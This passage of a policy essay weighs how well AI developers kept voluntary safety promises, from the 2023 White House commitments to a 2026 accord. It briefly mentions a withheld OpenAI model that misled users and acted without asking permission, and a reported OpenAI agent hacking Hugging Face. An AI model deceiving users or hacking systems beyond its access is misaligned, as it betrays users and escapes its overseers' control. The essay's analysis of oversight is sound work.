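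OpenAI may not have expected to gain by releasing the model. An assistant that misleads its users is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Alice doesn't need commitment power to turn down an assistant she knows will rob her. A harder test of OpenAI's commitment would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

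OpenAI also had no precise published rule to follow. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the *Preparedness Framework* sets no pass mark for honesty with users or for asking permission. It gives as an example of a possible safety argument that a model shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception, which leaves a lot to judgment. Different managers could have seen the same test results and released the model, and OpenAI's managers could judge the next one differently. To know whether OpenAI applies the same bar every time, outsiders would also need to see how the models it did release performed on these tests.

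### Giving someone else a veto

A developer can make its release rule more credible by giving the release decision to someone who would lose less from a delay. The company's board is the obvious candidate, but its directors also care about revenue and depend on managers for much of their information.

A board's check on the company depends partly on what happens if the board does nothing. At OpenAI, the release goes ahead unless the board steps in and overrules the chief executive. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. A hesitant director can therefore block approval at Anthropic by withholding consent.

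But Anthropic's rule doesn't give the trust a veto over every release. The company publishes these reports every three to six months, and they cover models already in public use, so the trust's approval may come after a release. The trust must also approve the choice of outside reviewers, but the reviewers can do no more than publish criticism.

Two vetoes can be much stronger than one. Suppose Alice tests every time and needs the approval of two advisers, who each turn down a thieving assistant 80% of the time. One adviser would not be enough to keep Bobble honest, because 80% is below the required 5/6. Two advisers stop 96% of thieves if they decide independently, but they would stop fewer if both relied on the same summary from Bobble, as a board and a trust might rely on the same company report.

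A veto can also be too easy to use. If an adviser stops 90% of thieving assistants, Bobble earns 15 on average by stealing. If the adviser also turns down more than 40% of honest assistants, Bobble earns less than 15 by being honest, so it steals. A government that blocks models for political reasons runs the same risk.

Unlike boards and trusts, governments can bind several developers at once. In the earlier example of two developers with faulty models, waiting costs each of them $200 million if the other releases but only $50 million if both wait. A government that made both wait would remove most of the cost of keeping the promise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, similarly calls for combining joint action by developers with government measures to keep safety in step with new abilities, but it leaves specific proposals for slowing development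 to a later document.

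## How past promises of AI testing were kept

Governments can make several developers wait at once, but from 2023 to 2026 the American and British governments mostly asked developers for voluntary promises. Breaking a promise usually carried no formal penalty, so the record is some evidence of how well reputation alone makes developers keep their word.

A kept promise is stronger evidence if it was expensive to keep. A company that publishes a promised report when skipping it would have saved $100,000 has shown that it will give up at least that much to keep a promise, but not that it would accept a test that delayed a $100 million launch.

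### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to "red-team" their models, which means probing them for dangerous abilities and other faults. The companies promised to use independent experts as well as their own staff for every major release covered. They also promised to publish their safety evaluations.

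The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that released a slightly weaker model had promised nothing about it. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The average for red-teaming was 35%.

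| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by its own staff | 7 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the listed risks | 2 |
| Publishing its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with evidence for all five. There was evidence that outsiders had tested models from Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI, but none that the companies' own staff had. It is hard to believe that all three never tested their models themselves, so some of the low scores probably reflect what companies chose to publish rather than what they did.

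Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish any evidence, and some may have withheld it for security reasons. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Several other companies hardly develop models of their own, so some of the commitments made little sense for them.

The scores may also be too generous because the team gave credit for fairly small steps. The wording was so vague that the two researchers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. The scores also can't show whether a company ran its tests because of the commitments or would have run them anyway.

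### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, including before release. Four more joined later. Each company also had to decide which risks would be intolerable and publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage them. The deadline was February 10, 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris.

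According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The other six, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. In December 2025, METR still listed the same six as having published nothing.

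Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index describes Z.ai as relying on Chinese government guidance. When the index gave Mistral a failing grade, the company replied that anyone can download its models and add the safety controls they need (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This may explain why Mistral leaves some safeguards to its customers, but not why it never published the framework it promised.

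A stricter standard gives a worse result. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, examined the original 16 companies just after the deadline and found that ten had failed to carry out at least one part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. xAI's was only a draft, and the company didn't publish a full version until August. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

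A company can also publish a framework that commits it to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found many commitments so vague that outsiders could neither predict what a company would do nor tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

In Seoul, the companies also made the much more demanding promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. As with the changes to Anthropic's release rules, some of the companies say a pause makes less sense if rivals carry on.

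It is hard to call this a breach of the Seoul promise, because companies set their own thresholds and can move them. The promise therefore commits them to little, since they can raise a threshold whenever a model reaches it. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

### Government tests before release

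At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. Five months later, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have given the UK's AI Safety Institute any access before a release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

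Access improved later in 2024. Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results. The 2025 study credited OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the government because of these agreements.

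In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it to the UK institute only afterwards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked the model. Under the commitments, companies had agreed to assess risks before release, but only to consider tests by outsiders, including governments, "as appropriate". Google could therefore argue that its own tests before release were enough, although testing a model after release can't inform the decision to release it.

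By 2026, government tests were routine for some developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that both government institutes had tested GPT-5.5, and that the UK institute had also received prototype safeguards and unpublished details of how they work. But no outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks, and the tests finished after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Future of Life Institute's index lists three private evaluators but no government institute. Late in the year, the UK institute was still testing models before release, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

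Outsiders can't easily check what happens in these tests. OpenAI says that the institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. Secrecy is reasonable for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but it makes it harder to tell whether a test was thorough and done in time.

The US government has been secretive about its own plans too. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The review lasts up to 30 days, and the government can't use it to block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). In August the White House said it had finished the testing framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date (Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework,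 keeps details under wraps* (2026)). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its agreement if they don't know what it agreed to.

### Late and missing safety reports

A safety report, often called a system card or model card, is the main way for customers to learn what tests a developer ran. Three American developers released important models without one in 2025:

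- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. It said the early version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it wouldn't publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the results were not yet public.

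OpenAI's explanation is the easiest to defend, because the 2023 commitments covered only new models above a certain level of ability. Google's is weaker, because members of the public were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro and calling it experimental did not reduce the risk to them. Hendrycks's statement might be accurate, but customers could not check it during the six weeks when they most needed the information.

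The lapses also show how much a company can gain from vague terms, since each company could choose which releases counted as "major" or "frontier" and when a release was complete. A promise to publish the report on the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model would leave much less room for argument.

California's law has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model since January 2026, so a missing report can now lead to a fine. But developers still differ in how much they disclose about outside testing. The Future of Life Institute looked for evidence up to June 2026 and found no public mention of outside testing before release for the leading models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 didn't specify any either. Z.ai said it had commissioned none.

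### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Later lists of the signatories name SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, are not listed.

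Each company made four commitments, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes. It would:

- adopt internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give the staff who oversee the models enough authority to stop them hacking into other systems;
- submit to independent assessment;
- have an independent committee of its board review progress.

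The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on these after meeting the administration's AI task force on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. Stan lists five:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
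| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to get independent directors together to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The accord is a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised for being vague and having no system to monitor them. The new promises are public and most have a date, so a journalist can ask each of the six companies on January 1 who its auditor is. A company that doesn't answer when the others do will look bad.

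Signing together with rivals also helps. A company that is alone in hiring an auditor may worry that its competitors will save money and time by not hiring one, but here they have all promised to do the same. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said developers were "moving together as one", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start".

The signatories also have a better record than most. All six published a framework after Seoul, although xAI's was at first only a draft. The 2025 study covered all of them except xAI and found public evidence of outside testing for all five. The signatories will probably hire their auditors on time.

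But hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size. Suppose a contract costs $5 million and an audit that found a serious problem would delay a launch worth $100 million. A company would then need a commitment power of $5 million to keep the December promise, but $100 million to let the audit delay the launch. The accord sets a deadline only for hiring the auditor.

It also has no date by which the auditors must finish, and the published deadlines don't include one for making the results public. If an audit began in January and took a year, a company that releases models as often as OpenAI could have replaced the audited models several times before anyone read the results.

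Some of the accord's wording is also weak. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its promise. The companies write their own minimum standards, and the accord doesn't define who counts as independent, as some auditors have complained.

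An internal team can also fail if managers ignore it. Duball cites a New York Times report, published the day of the accord, that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before one of its agents hacked Hugging Face. Giving safety staff real authority could be the most useful of the four commitments, but probably the hardest for outsiders to check.

There are no penalties for breaking any of these promises. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

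The government has other ways to hurt a company that annoys it. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company might therefore hire an auditor partly to stay on good terms with the administration. But it can't know whether skipping the audit would bring a similar order, or whether doing it would prevent one.

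Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to keep each part. For the accord, that would mean a report by March 29, 2027. The report would require little of the companies and make it much easier to see which promises they had kept.

### Comparing the promises

| Promise | Specific? | Dated? | Checkable by outsiders? | Costly to break? | Kept? |
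|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of major models (White House, 2023) | Partly | At each release | Only if the company publishes evidence | No penalty | Public evidence for 8 of 16 |
| Publishing safety evaluations (White House, 2023) | Partly | At each release | Yes | No penalty until state law in 2026 | 5 of 16 by the end of 2024 |
| Government tests before release (Bletchley, 2023) | No | Before release | Partly | No penalty | By some developers, mostly from mid-2024 |
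| Publishing a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Partly | February 10, 2025 | Yes | No penalty | 12 of 20 by March 2025 |
| No release if risks stay too high (Seoul, 2024) | No | No | Hardly | No penalty | Unclear, and four companies weakened related pledges |
| Hiring an auditor (accord, 2026) | Partly | December 31, 2026 | If the company names the auditor | No penalty | Not yet due |
| Minimum standards for controls (accord, 2026) | No | January 31, 2027 | Only if the company publishes them | No penalty | Not yet due |

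These results are only weak evidence that setting a date helps companies keep a promise. Although 60% of companies published a framework after Seoul and only 50% had public evidence of outside testing, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, and different companies made the two promises.

Ten companies promised both to publish a framework and to have outside testing, which allows a slightly fairer comparison. Eight of them published a framework, and six had evidence of outside testing. The difference comes from Amazon and Microsoft, which published frameworks but no evidence of outside testing that satisfied the researchers. Two companies are far too few to settle whether companies keep one promise more often than the other. Amazon and Microsoft may also have had the testing done without publishing anything about it, while anyone can check whether a framework was published.

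Who made a promise seems to matter at least as much as its wording. All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, at the end of 2024 published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 companies that signed in Seoul. The six members also averaged 74% on the White House commitments, while the other companies averaged 41%. These six are large, well known and closely watched, so they may lose more by breaking a promise. They also have more staff to write documents.

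Most of the frameworks appeared around the time of the Paris summit, but many were too vague for outsiders to check. This suggests that a deadline does more to get a document published than to make it precise. The accord could similarly result in six auditors hired by December 31 but little agreement on what they should examine.

We can't tell from the record whether penalties would help, because none of the promises carried a penalty when the companies made them. The best evidence still comes from the Gujarat factories and the American paper mills, where regulators could punish companies and sometimes did.
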